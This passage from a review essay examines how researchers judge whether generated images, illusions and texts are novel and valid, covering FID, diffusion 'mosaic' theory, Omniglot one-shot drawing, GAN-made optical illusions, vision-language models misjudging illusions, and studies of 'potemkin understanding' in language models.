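When a training set is too large to control, researchers often compare generated pictures with real ones statistically. The best-known measure is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. A program passes both sets of pictures through Inception v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and records a list of features for each picture. It then summarises each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features, and calculates

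FID = ‖μ<sub>r</sub> − μ<sub>g</sub>‖² + Tr(Σ<sub>r</sub> + Σ<sub>g</sub> − 2(Σ<sub>r</sub>Σ<sub>g</sub>)<sup>1/2</sup>),

where r stands for real and g for generated. A low value is good, and zero means that the two summaries are identical.

Precision and recall separate two kinds of mismatch that FID combines. Precision is the share of generated pictures that lie close to real ones in feature space, and recall is the share of real pictures that lie close to generated ones. A model that makes a few excellent pictures over and over has high precision and low recall.

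A program that returned its training photographs would score perfectly on all three measures when compared with those photographs. Zhao and colleagues defined precision as the share of generated combinations that were in the training set, so in their experiments falling precision was the sign of novelty. Good scores don't establish validity either. A clock whose hour hand is in the wrong place for its minute hand may have almost the same features as a real clock, and so count towards high precision. Drawing unusual times correctly may even make a model's FID worse.

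*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) makes a finer comparison, between 10,000 captioned pictures from a large web dataset and the counterparts that four older image models generated from the same captions. The comparison uses 32,000 components from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a picture's features down into a few active components from a long list. Bird feeders, DVDs and blank white space on documents were much rarer in the generated pictures, while palm trees and wood textures were more common. Rare features tended to show the largest mismatches.

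Comparing how often features occur in original and generated pictures can reveal which features a model leaves out, but matching frequencies are not evidence that the generated pictures are new. When Bohacek and colleagues looked at the generated pictures whose components best matched the originals, they found what appeared to be memorised templates, with the same clothing outlines or arrangements of objects. The method also misses anything that the underlying networks do not represent, and 10,000 pictures may be too few for the rarest features. Bohacek and colleagues state in a heading that image models cannot produce unseen concepts, but their analysis in that section compares only how often features occur.

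### New images made from local patches

A diffusion model that learned its task perfectly would produce only copies. Suppose the training pictures are x₁ to x<sub>N</sub>, and the model receives a noisy picture z. The best estimate of the clean picture is an average of the training pictures, weighted by how likely each is to be the one under the noise:

x̂ = Σ w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>, with w<sub>i</sub> proportional to exp(−‖z − α<sub>t</sub>x<sub>i</sub>‖² / 2σ<sub>t</sub>²).

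Here α<sub>t</sub> and σ<sub>t</sub> are the strengths of the picture and the noise at stage t. When the noise is strong, many training pictures have similar weights and the average is a blur. As the noise decreases, one weight approaches 1 and the rest approach 0, so the process ends at a training picture. Real diffusion models often produce pictures unlike any in their training sets, so they must depart from this ideal process. In the experiments in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, copying began only late in training, which is consistent with this.

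Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attribute the shortfall to two properties of convolutional networks. The network estimates each pixel from a limited area around it, and it applies the same procedure everywhere in the picture. Under these restrictions, the best estimate is still a weighted average, but the weights depend on how well small patches match, and a matching patch can come from any position in any training picture. Different parts of the output can therefore follow different training pictures, producing a mosaic in which neighbouring patches fit together. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of regions. If 20 regions could each follow any of 10 pictures, there would be 10²⁰ combinations, although many would not fit together.

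Kamb and Ganguli used the theory to predict the outputs of trained networks on four collections of small images (objects, clothes, digits and faces). After they tuned one quantity that varies over the stages of denoising, their predictions had a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

A picture can therefore be new as a whole even if the model has learned no rule about how its parts fit together. A mosaic of clock photographs might take the area around the hour hand from a clock at 10:10 and the area around the minute hand from a clock at 3:45. The hour hand would be just past the 10 and the minute hand on the 9, but on a working clock at 10:45 the hour hand is most of the way to the 11. Each patch would look right and a nearest-neighbour search would find no copy, but the clock would be invalid because the coupling between the hands relates distant parts of the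 picture.

Current image models may not work only in this way, because many networks also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. For networks with attention, the theory's median r² fell to about 0.77 on the pictures of objects. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that attention helps make the mosaic coherent. To find rules about the whole picture, one would look at the part of the output that their theory does not predict.

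A tester can choose recombinations that a model using patches alone is unlikely to get right. In *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning*, Zhou, Feinman and Lake (2023) studied "alien figures" made from one to three simple shapes. Some kinds of figure followed an abstract rule, for example that the same shape must appear twice, whichever shape it is. If a model has seen matching pairs of several shapes, asking it for a pair of a different shape tests whether it has learned that the two parts must match.

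The same study gives one of the few workable ways to detect a new structure. Its main computer model searches for short programs that could have generated its examples, so the researchers know what kinds of figure it can build. Both the people and the model made convincing new figures by recombining parts, but the people sometimes rearranged parts in ways the model could not. Nobody has a comparable list of possible structures for photographs, and people usually judge a structure to be new because nobody has found an earlier case.

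### Generating from a single example

Another way to limit copying is to show the model something unfamiliar. Omniglot is a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Its creators released it in 2015 as a challenge to learn a new character from one drawing and use that knowledge in several ways, including drawing new examples. Tiedemann and colleagues gave people a similar task with unfamiliar outlines.

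In *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) review the results, including those of their own three-stage program, Bayesian Program Learning.

1. From 30 alphabets, with recordings of the pen movements, the program learns which strokes are common and how they tend to join.
2. Given one picture of a character from another alphabet, it searches for probable ways of drawing it, including the number of strokes, their shapes and where each attaches.
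3. It keeps that plan and varies the details of the pen movements to draw new examples.

The researchers evaluated the drawings with a "visual Turing test", in which judges tried to tell drawings by people from drawings by the program. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The judges averaged 52%, and only 3 of the 48 were reliably above chance. If that means the usual 5% threshold, about two or three would get there by luck. Accuracy rose to 80% when the program could not use what it had learned from other characters about how drawings vary, and to 65% when it had to treat each character as a single stroke, so the judges were not simply careless.

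Neural networks had not matched this by 2019. According to Lake and colleagues, some networks varied a character too much and others too little, and many of their strokes were poorly formed. They doubted these drawings would pass a visual Turing test, though nobody had run one. Feinman and Lake extended their hybrid model to draw new examples from one picture in *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (2020). They thought many of the drawings looked human-made, despite some sloppy joins between strokes, but they too left the Turing test for later.

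Zou and Kurtz (2024), in *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning*, did run the test, on a much simpler system that learns a character from one drawing, without training on any others. The system treats the drawing's inked pixels as a cloud of points and describes them with 6 to 10 overlapping blobs (Gaussian distributions). It samples from the blobs to make 500 slightly different versions of the character, trains a small variational autoencoder on them, and thins the autoencoder's outputs into strokes.

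Twenty judges compared sets of four human drawings with sets of four machine drawings. They correctly identified which set was which 52.33% of the time across three tasks, and Zou and Kurtz describe the machine drawings as broadly indistinguishable from human work. The most important result here is from the task of drawing new examples of a given character, where the judges were right 57.5% of the time, significantly above chance (p = 0.04). They did no better than chance on the other two tasks, which were to invent new characters, either for a given alphabet or freely. With only 20 judges, though, the study could easily have missed a small difference.

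### Passing for human work

Even a score of exactly 50% would not show that the drawings were valid. A person can draw a character badly enough to turn it into another one, and a program that imitated such mistakes would pass as human. A neatly typeset A is obviously made by a machine but is still an A. The test does not establish novelty either, since a program that copied people's drawings would pass it easily.

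Zou and Kurtz also asked which set did a better job of making four new examples of the character, which is much closer to a question about validity. The judges chose the machine's drawings 59.5% of the time. So they could tell the machine's work from human work slightly more often than chance, and also tended to prefer it. But the preferred set may still contain drawings that are not the right character, because the judges were only comparing two sets.

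A more direct measure is whether a judge who sees only the new drawing can say which character it is. On its own, this rewards copying, because an exact copy of the example is as recognisable as the example itself. Boutin, Singhal and colleagues (2022), in *Diversity vs. Recognizability*, therefore scored variety as well. For recognisability, a classifier received one example of each of 20 characters and had to identify the generated drawing. For diversity, they converted N drawings of a character into features f(v<sub>i</sub>) and took the standard deviation:

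σ = √( Σ (f(v<sub>i</sub>) − f̄)² / (N − 1) ),

where f̄ is the mean. A model that always returns the example scores zero. The aim is to match the variety in human drawings, since a model could get a very high diversity score by scribbling.

Boutin and colleagues tested two families of models. Those based on generative adversarial networks made recognisable but very similar drawings, while variational autoencoders made varied drawings that were harder to recognise. FID would have combined these two failures into one number. It is also unreliable here because its estimates are biased even with 50,000 pictures, and Omniglot has only 20 drawings per character.

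The diversity and recognisability scores both depend on the networks that compute them. Across characters, diversity scores from two ways of extracting features had a correlation of 0.86, while recognisability scores from two classifiers had a correlation of only 0.62. The diversity score measures only how much the outputs differ from each other, so copies of 20 different training drawings would score well.

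Current models can also produce more varied output that is less recognisable. *PainterBench* (2026) tested drawings by 14 language models that use drawing tools. On average, drawings by 11 of the models were rated more creative than human drawings, but only four models' drawings were rated more recognisable. Overall, the models' drawings scored 0.45 for recognisability, compared with 0.53 for the human ones. The benchmark also measures how far each drawing is from the ten most similar drawings in a human collection. This distance is a reasonable measure of how unusual a drawing is, but it cannot rule out copying, because the collection is not the models' training data.

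### Unfamiliar objects in new settings

Omniglot characters are black lines on a white background, so the setting hardly varies. In *Can generative models generate novel objects the same as familiar objects?*, a study from Google, Xue (2025) tested whether image models can learn an unfamiliar object from examples and then place it in other contexts, as people can. Xue left the image model unchanged and adjusted only the numbers that represent a new word in the prompt, until prompts with that word produced the object. Xue did the same for familiar objects, also starting from random numbers, so a known name gave them no advantage. In a survey, people judged that the models had learned familiar objects better than unfamiliar ones in some settings.

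That is modest evidence that success with familiar objects overstates how well a model can generalise from a few examples. A model asked for a cat in a kitchen may already have trained on thousands of cats, some of them in kitchens. But a failure with an unfamiliar object is hard to interpret, because the adjustment may have produced the wrong numbers for the new word even if the model could draw the object.

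## When a generated instance counts as valid

A new instance must also be valid, and someone or something has to judge that. The judge can assess a clock or a haiku from the output alone, by measuring angles or counting syllables. Optical illusions are harder to judge because they are defined by their effect on a viewer.

In the textbook example of a visual illusion, two squares are the same grey, but the one on a black background looks lighter than the one on a white background. The image counts as an illusion because it meets two conditions: the squares are physically equal, and people see them as different. A photometer, which measures light, can confirm only the first. Strong contrast, stripes and concentric rings are typical of illusions, but an image can have all three without misleading anyone.

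### A network trained on pictures of illusions

Williams and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Optical Illusions Images Dataset*, tried to teach a network to make illusions from examples. They collected 6,725 images from two websites and picked out 500 that had an immediate visual effect. Then they trained a generative adversarial network for seven hours on one graphics processor, without tuning its settings. They report that it created "nothing of value".

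Williams and Yampolskiy attribute this to the network having no visual system to check its attempts against. An artist who designs an illusion looks at each attempt, adds or removes something, and looks again. Lana Sinapayen, who studies artificial perception, similarly told Communications of the ACM that people alter an image by hand until they are satisfied. A network that trains only on finished illusions cannot do this. Williams and Yampolskiy suggested having a person give feedback during training, or giving the network an accurate model of human vision to deceive.

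That may be right, but their experiment is also consistent with three duller explanations.

- There were too few images. The face generators that inspired the attempt trained on 30,000 pictures of one kind of thing, whereas Williams and Yampolskiy estimate that static illusions come in perhaps a few dozen kinds, with only a few thousand images in all.
- The training was poor. Williams, in *Data Download and Initial Neural Network Training Results*, a blog post from April 2018, describes a single full run in which every picture in a batch eventually looked the same. He blames this partly on his own choice of settings.
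- The category was too mixed. Williams and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Optical Illusion Images Dataset*, the journal version, say that the collection included many images that were not illusions, such as puzzle solutions with the hidden object circled.

The blog post says the network trained on the full collection, while both papers say it trained on the hand-picked images. Either there were two runs or one description is wrong. The choice of training set matters because the full collection was more mixed, while the 500 hand-picked images are very few to train on.

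The output supports the more mundane explanations. According to the journal version, the pictures had sharp edges and plausible shading but resembled nothing in the dataset. If the network had lacked only a visual system, we would expect its pictures to look like illusions but not work as illusions. It had not learned even the typical features, so its failure is almost no evidence about whether it could have learned the essential one. MIT Technology Review's 2018 headline, *Neural networks don't understand what optical illusions are*, goes far beyond what one untuned run can support.

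Williams and Yampolskiy trained classifiers to sort the images by type, and suspected that the classifiers succeeded by using surface features such as high-contrast shapes. As a better test, the journal version suggests "deactivating" an illusion while leaving its appearance almost unchanged. In Skye's Oblique Grating, for example, the illusion disappears if alternate check marks are not at right angles to the others. A model that has learned only the pattern's typical appearance might still classify the altered image as an illusion.

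### Adding a model of vision

A year later, *Synthesizing Visual Illusions Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues, 2019) did add a model of vision. Its system has two discriminators.

1. The generator turns random numbers into a background of 32 by 32 pixels.
2. A program pastes two identical grey targets onto it.
3. The illusion discriminator passes the picture through a fixed model of vision and measures how much the model's response to one target differs from its response to the other.
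4. The background discriminator assesses whether the background looks like a real one, for instance a photograph of a texture.

Training adjusts the generator to satisfy a weighted combination of the two. The model of vision was either ODOG, an established model of human brightness perception, or RestoreNet, a small network trained to remove blur and noise from pictures.

Ten people looked at 100 of the resulting images and said which square was lighter, or that they saw no difference. They saw the intended illusion 69.5% of the time, no illusion 22.8% of the time and the opposite illusion 7.7% of the time. The images were a random sample of those that the vision model classed as illusions, so these figures also show how often human viewers disagree with that model. Viewers disagreed with the vision model more sharply about stripes at 45°, where the system met its designers' specification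 but the effect was too weak for people to see.

The generator in this experiment learned from textures, not from pictures of illusions. When the researchers switched off the background discriminator and skipped the preliminary training, it soon produced the same picture every time, a version of the textbook illusion with the grey squares. This is good evidence for the remedy that Williams and Yampolskiy proposed, but weaker evidence for their diagnosis, because nobody has trained a comparable network, without a model of vision, on a large, clean set of illusions.

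The designers supplied the physical half of the essential feature by pasting in equal targets, and they also set the standard for the perceptual half. The generator's contribution was to discover backgrounds that met this standard, though it could not have checked them alone.

Sinapayen and Watanabe (2021), in *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans*, applied a similar approach to still images that appear to move. Their model of vision was PredNet, a network that predicts the next frame of a video and was trained on footage that visitors filmed at an amusement park.

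1. A small network draws a pattern of concentric rings.
2. PredNet receives 20 copies of the image as though they were frames of a video. The correct prediction is the same image again, so any predicted movement is an error.
3. A program measures the predicted movement and calculates a score, with a weight of 0.7 for how well the directions agree and 0.3 for strength.
4. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the best-scoring drawing networks, changes them at random and repeats the process until the score reaches 0.8.

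In March 2025, 293 people rated ten images, eight of them from this system. The greyscale images with predicted rotation had higher median ratings than the classic 1979 Fraser-Wilcox illusion, but much lower ratings than Rotating Snakes, the strongest known illusion of this type. The two colour images had a median rating of zero, although both had passed the model's threshold of 0.8.

Whether the colour images count as valid depends on the criterion. About a third of the participants saw some motion in them, and nobody saw any in the control image. A tester who requires an effect on most viewers would reject the images, while one who requires only a larger effect than the control's would accept them. Testers should choose the criterion before they see the results, as with the tolerance for a clock hand.

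Sinapayen and Watanabe built more of the essential feature into their system than the word "evolutionary" suggests. They fixed the layout of the rings, in which neighbouring bands run in opposite directions, much as in Rotating Snakes. They also developed the scoring rules by trial and error. They show images from other rules, in which PredNet predicted motion but neither they nor the people they asked saw any. So human judgments of motion had shaped the search before the survey began. Within these limits, the system found the shading patterns itself, including close matches to two illusions that people had designed earlier.

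Researchers also dispute how closely PredNet resembles human vision. *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks* (2023) examines PredNet's response to a wider range of motion stimuli and compares retrained copies of the network. On the other side, *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images* uses a predictive network to pick out parts of ordinary pictures. The researchers arranged two of these parts into rings, and five people tended to see each ring rotate in a particular direction.

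### Illusions made to a formula

Other systems start from a formula for the illusion. *Visual Anagrams* is a method for making pictures that show one thing upright and another after someone rotates them, and *Visual Anagrams* (2023) applies it with ordinary text-to-image diffusion models. At each step of denoising, the model makes one estimate of the noise for the picture as it stands, using prompt c₁, and another for the transformed picture, using prompt c₂. The program reverses the transformation on the second estimate and averages the two:

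ε̂ = ½ [ε<sub>θ</sub>(z<sub>t</sub>, t, c₁) + v⁻¹(ε<sub>θ</sub>(v(z<sub>t</sub>), t, c₂))],

where v is the transformation, such as a half turn. The designers therefore supplied the essential feature, that the picture has two readings related by v, and worked out mathematically which transformations are possible. The diffusion model supplied the knowledge of what each subject looks like. According to *Structure-Semantic Co-optimized Latent Diffusion Model for Fast Visual Anagram Synthesis* (2026), averaging can still produce a compromise that shows neither subject properly.

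A related method makes hybrid images, whose appearance changes with size or viewing distance. Creative Bloq's *These bizarre AI optical illusions made me do a double take* describes the results and traces the idea for such images to Aude Oliva and colleagues, so here too the formula came from people.

Pictures with two readings are illusions only in a broad sense, since a viewer can look at them without being wrong about anything. *The Art of Deception* (2024) uses a diffusion model to make illusions in the narrower sense. The method puts two identical patches into a scene that follows a text prompt, and adds a perceptual term that rewards scenes in which the patches should appear different. Fifteen people judged 40 of these images and called the patches different 64% of the time on average. The designers again specified that the patches had to be identical and should look different, and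 the model found a realistic scene that met both requirements.

A program can generate known kinds of illusion without learning. *BRI3L* (2024) generated 22,366 brightness illusions of five types by varying sizes and grey levels, and then validated the collection in experiments on people. The program had no visual system and only applied formulas that people had already found to work. Williams and Yampolskiy's argument is therefore best read as a claim about discovering new kinds of illusion.

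Even an instance that follows a familiar formula can fail, though. *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (2025) describes a set of 30 illusions that included two versions of the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer. The researchers dropped both versions after testing the illusions on people.

### Requests to current image models

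Nobody appears to have published a test of how well new illusions generated by current image models work on people. The closest work is *Do you see what I see?* (2025), which presents more than 200 pictures that each show two animals at once. The researchers made them with ChatGPT-4 and 4o by repeatedly revising their prompts, and remark that creating meaningful illusions is "inherently difficult". Most of the pictures are black and white because convincing colour ones were harder to get. Since people looked at the attempts and changed the prompts, the collection doesn't show how often a single request succeeds.

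Image models may nevertheless have learned something about human vision from ordinary pictures. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports that Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Muse could recognise four images that people can see in two ways or that appear to contain a face, and could recreate them from matching prompts. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) cites work that found human-like brightness shifts inside diffusion models. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) makes a similar claim about several kinds of denoising network.

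This fits the results for RestoreNet, which had trained only to restore damaged pictures. People saw the intended illusion in 67.8% of judgements of images made with it, compared with 71.2% for images made with ODOG. Gomez-Villa and colleagues warn against ranking the two, because they tuned the system by hand. A diffusion model also trains by removing noise, so it might already contain a usable model of vision. But even if it responds to illusions as people do, it may not be able to use that response to design one on request.

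### Reporting an illusion where there is none

Vision-language models would be inexpensive judges for such a test. Their main weakness is that their training data includes descriptions of the famous illusions, so they may reproduce learned answers instead of basing their answers on the image.

Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, drew ten images that resemble famous illusions but contain no trick. The Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, has two arrows whose equal shafts look unequal, and in Ullman's version the shafts really are very different lengths. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini called most of these images illusions, and called all or nearly all of them illusions when the prompt began with "In the following visual illusion". They also reported illusions in some of the plain control images.

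Newer models made the same kind of mistake. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) altered classic illusions so that the correct answer was reversed and people could easily see the change. A model was counted as correct only if it answered both a question such as "Are the two targets the same?" and its opposite correctly, so random guessing would score 25%. GPT-5 scored 91.72% on the original illusions and 4.45% on the altered ones.

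Memory was only part of the problem, because GPT-5's score also fell, from 96.55% to 52.24%, on matched images without the parts that cause the illusion. Sun and colleagues divide the drop on the illusion images by this drop to get 1.97, and conclude that the model's memory overrode what was in the image. The Qwen models had ratios below 1, which suggests they had more general trouble with the pictures.

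The most recent results are more favourable. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, made 300 new drawings of 25 illusions, some of which reversed the parts that cause the illusion while others left them out. In October 2026, Watanabe asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 about every drawing in many different ways and collected 460,800 answers.

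With thinking switched on, Sonnet was told the truth about the figure and then asked how it looked. When it chose a side, it chose the one predicted by the illusion 85% of the time. A fixed preference for left or right can't explain this, because reversing the illusion cancels out any such preference. The drawing detectably influenced Sonnet's answers in the predicted direction for 16 of the 25 illusions.

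Watanabe removed the cause of the illusion from drawings of four other figures, and both models still gave the illusion answer in 90–100% of calls. One figure was the Kanizsa triangle, in which three notched discs normally make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. Turning the notches outwards removes the illusion, but the models' answers still included the triangle. If these models judged validity, a generator that produced only failed Kanizsa triangles would appear to have a validity rate of at least 90%.

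Watanabe did not test people, and says the data cannot show whether the models respond to the drawings as people do or have only learned how people describe such figures. This may not matter much when a model judges familiar illusions, as long as its answers change when the effect disappears. It matters more for a new kind of illusion, because the model cannot have learned descriptions of it.

The wording of the question also matters. When Watanabe asked what was physically true, Sonnet gave the illusion answer in fewer than 1% of calls. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, reached 90.48% accuracy on a set of 630 images with Claude Opus 4.6, partly by editing each image to weaken the illusion. That is sensible for finding out whether two lines are equal, but it weakens the effect that a judge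 of illusions has to detect.

### Kinds of judge

No single judge suits every category, and each tends to go wrong in its own way.

| Judge | Categories it suits | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|
| Formal checker | Those with an explicit rule, such as haiku defined by syllables | Accepts anything that meets the rule, even if the rule is wrong |
| Physical measurement | Those defined by a measurable property, such as length or brightness | Misses any effect on a viewer |
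| Experiment on people | Those defined by such an effect, such as illusions | Results vary with the viewers, the conditions and the question |
| Expert panel | Those that take training to recognise, such as styles of typeface | Experts may apply shared conventions or answer from memory |
| Another model | Those with simple visible features, in large numbers | Accepts whatever looks familiar |
| The model itself | Few, except as a cheap first filter | May repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake |

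A formal checker is only as good as its rule. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) uses a drawing program with one setting for the strength of an illusion and another for the real difference between the targets. A checker could read both settings correctly and still approve a Ponzo illusion that fooled nobody. A photometer has the same limitation because it measures light rather than what people perceive.

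Experiments on people measure the effect directly, but they need careful controls. Some brightness illusions reverse when the viewer moves closer or further away, so Gomez-Villa and colleagues fixed the viewing distance and used a calibrated monitor. Reversed and deactivated versions help with human judges too. If people report motion in a deactivated image as often as in the original, they are probably responding to the question or to the general look of the pattern.

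Experts can help design such an experiment, as they did for *BRI3L*, but they are not always the best participants. Ullman points out that someone who knows the famous illusions might glance at a version without the illusion and confidently say that two different squares are equally bright. Experts are more useful where membership depends on knowledge, such as when deciding whether a short Japanese poem is a haiku or a senryū.

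A model that judges its own work may repeat the errors it made when generating it. *Hidden 3D Pictures*, an April 2024 post on AI Weirdness, gives an informal example. Asked to make pictures out of keyboard characters, ChatGPT produced one that clearly read "BLLk". It said the picture read "BLUFF", and in a new chat it said "ERROR". That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, but a judge that shares the generator's training is still a poor independent check.

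Judges can also divide the work. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, found that a vision-language model agreed with people 94.7% of the time on easy questions about generated pictures, such as whether there are many dice. Because they did not trust the model to count the dice, they have it mark each die with a box and check the marks, and an ordinary program counts the boxes and adds up the numbers. If the marking repeatedly fails, they leave the picture out of the score.

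Leaving out unclear cases avoids some wrong verdicts, but it can bias the validity rate. Hu and colleagues say that marking may fail because text is unreadable or because the objects are not the ones the program expected. Many of those pictures are presumably invalid, so a model could score higher if its worst pictures are impossible to judge. Hu and colleagues report the number of excluded pictures, which at least lets readers see how large this effect could be.

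## Defining, recognising and producing a concept in language

A language model can both describe a category and produce instances of it, so researchers can test it in more ways than they can test an image model. Someone can show they grasp a concept by defining it, classifying examples, producing an example that meets given constraints, or editing an example so that it enters or leaves the category.

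In game theory, a strategy is strictly dominant if it gives a player a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the other player does. Suppose we ask for a game in which only one player has a strictly dominant strategy, that strategy pays either 7 or 4, and all eight payoffs are different. The game below meets these constraints. Player 1 chooses the row and receives the first number in each cell.

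| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 7, 2 | 4, 8 |
| Bottom | 5, 6 | 1, 3 |

Top is strictly dominant for Player 1 because it yields 7 instead of 5 against Left and 4 instead of 1 against Right. Player 2 has no strictly dominant strategy, because Right is better against Top and Left is better against Bottom. The most famous example, the prisoner's dilemma, would not qualify here because both of its players have a strictly dominant strategy. Editing the 1 to a 9 would remove our game from the category, because Bottom would then be better against Right. Asking a student whether Top is strictly dominant in the edited table would be a classification task.

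Teachers seldom set all four tasks, because people who can do one can usually do the others. Several studies have tested whether this is also true of language models.

### The Generative AI Paradox

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) tested the leading models of its time, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its hypothesis is that a model's ability to generate good outputs does not depend on understanding them, and can therefore exceed it. People, by contrast, nearly always need a basic understanding before they can produce expert work. If g is performance at generating, u is performance at understanding and t is a task, the hypothesis is

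g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⇒ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε,

where ε is some reasonably large margin. In words, a person who generates as well as the model should understand clearly better.

Understanding cannot be observed directly, so the study used two substitutes. In the selective test, a model had to choose the right answer from a list, for a task it could also answer without one. In the interrogative test, it had to answer questions about its own output.

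The selective test covered 13 language datasets, on tasks such as continuing a dialogue or summarising an article. On 10 of them, at least one of the two models did better than people at generating and worse at choosing, and on 7 both did. The results depended heavily on which wrong options were offered. In one summarisation task, GPT-4 chose correctly 100% of the time when the wrong summaries were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People remained accurate in both cases. The models also made frequent errors in the interrogative test. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one.

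The comparison with people is less solid than the formula makes it seem. The researchers assumed, without measuring it, that people would be nearly perfect at answering questions about their own writing. In the image experiments, Midjourney made the pictures and other models, such as CLIP and BLIP-2, answered the questions, so a wrong answer from BLIP-2 is no evidence about what Midjourney has learned. The language results are better evidence, but they concern whole tasks, and a model can choose a bad summary for many reasons unrelated to any particular concept.

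### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues narrowed the question to individual concepts. They first asked why a short exam is good evidence that a person understands something, and answered with four definitions.

- X is the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples.
- An interpretation is a function f: X → {0, 1}, which gives 1 to the strings it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. The correct interpretation is f*.
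- F<sub>h</sub> is the set of interpretations that people can have, and F<sub>l</sub> is the set that language models can have.
- A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings such that any f in F<sub>h</sub> that agrees with f* on all of S must be f*.

Suppose people interpret "haiku" in only three ways: as lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, as lines of 5, 8 and 5, or as any three lines. A single poem of 5, 8 and 5 syllables would then be a keystone set, because only someone with the correct interpretation would reject it. A model that accepted poems of 5, 7 and 5 syllables unless they were about winter would also reject this poem and pass the exam, but it would wrongly reject every haiku about winter.

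Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress visitors. Formally, f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*. Each string that the model gets wrong, such as a winter haiku, is a potemkin. An exam designed for people would not look for this mistake because no person makes it. The exam is therefore guaranteed to work for models if F<sub>l</sub> = F<sub>h</sub>. (Strictly, it is enough for every interpretation in F<sub>l</sub> to be in F<sub>h</sub> as well.)

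In their main experiment, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts (12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases) and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then looked at how the models handled the concepts they had defined correctly.

The classification task used poems from competitions held after the models' training, games written by economics PhD students, and Reddit posts that psychologists had checked for particular biases. The generation task added constraints, so a model might have to illustrate a literary technique in a piece about friendship that used dialogue and the word "gravity", or illustrate two biases while avoiding a third. In the editing task, a model might have to complete a haiku, or add a line to a Reddit post to make clear that its writer did not have a certain bias.

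| Task | Failure rate after a correct definition | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (rescaled) | 0.55 | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generation | 0.40 | 0.23 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Editing | 0.40 | 0.29 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2-VL) |

The score of 0.55 in the first row means that the models got about 28% of the classification questions wrong, a lower error rate than in the other two tasks. Guessing would get half of these questions wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1.

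The models all date from 2024 or early 2025 and are several generations behind those available in October 2026. The rates are evidence that those models could define a concept correctly and still fail to use it correctly, but they are not estimates for current models.

### What the failures measure

A valid definition is weak evidence that a model understands a concept, because the definition can be close to a copy. Textbooks and websites define "haiku" thousands of times, but a haiku about friendship containing the word "gravity" probably has to be new. Models may therefore define concepts better than they use them partly because repeating an instance is easier than producing a new one.

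The extra constraints make the generation results harder to interpret. Averaged across the seven models with equal weight, the failure rate was about 71% in game theory and 16% for psychological biases. This gap is more likely due to the grading than to the models understanding the spotlight effect so much better than a best response. A program checked the games against exact numerical constraints, while psychologists judged the stories. The prompts for dominance, for example, specified some of the payoffs, so a game with a dominant strategy but one wrong payoff would presumably have counted as a failure, even though the mistake has nothing to do with dominance.

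Some prompts for symmetric games appear impossible to satisfy because they require every number in the table to be unique, counting both players' payoffs together. In a symmetric game, each player gets what the other would get if they swapped strategies, so every payoff of Player 1 is also a payoff of Player 2. This affects only one of the nine game-theory concepts, so it cannot explain the high failure rate by itself.

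A model might also know what a concept requires but be unable to produce an example of it, just as many people can define a somersault but not do one. In the example that opens the paper, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that the word did not rhyme. The last answer suggests that GPT-4o could apply the concept of rhyme when judging a poem, even though it had failed to do so when completing one.

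These objections do not apply to classification, which does not require a model to compose anything or satisfy constraints. The main doubt there is whether the tasks are hard even for people who understand the concepts. Whether someone's Reddit post shows "naive cynicism" is a matter of opinion, and classification errors were generally most frequent for the biases. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that the tasks are easy for such people, and give selected examples of mistakes that people would not make, but they did not test a comparison group of people.

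### Whether people's misunderstandings are orderly

That omission matters because the argument depends on people misunderstanding concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. If people could also define a concept correctly and then misapply it, a definition would not be a keystone for them either.

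People who can define a concept sometimes fail to recognise examples of it. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, cite earlier work by Lupyan in which people who could state the difference between odd and even numbers often mistook 798 for an odd one. Many who answered correctly still said that it was "less even" than 400. The mistakes about 798 go further than the finding that 3 seems a better example of an odd number than 447, because people put the number in the wrong category.

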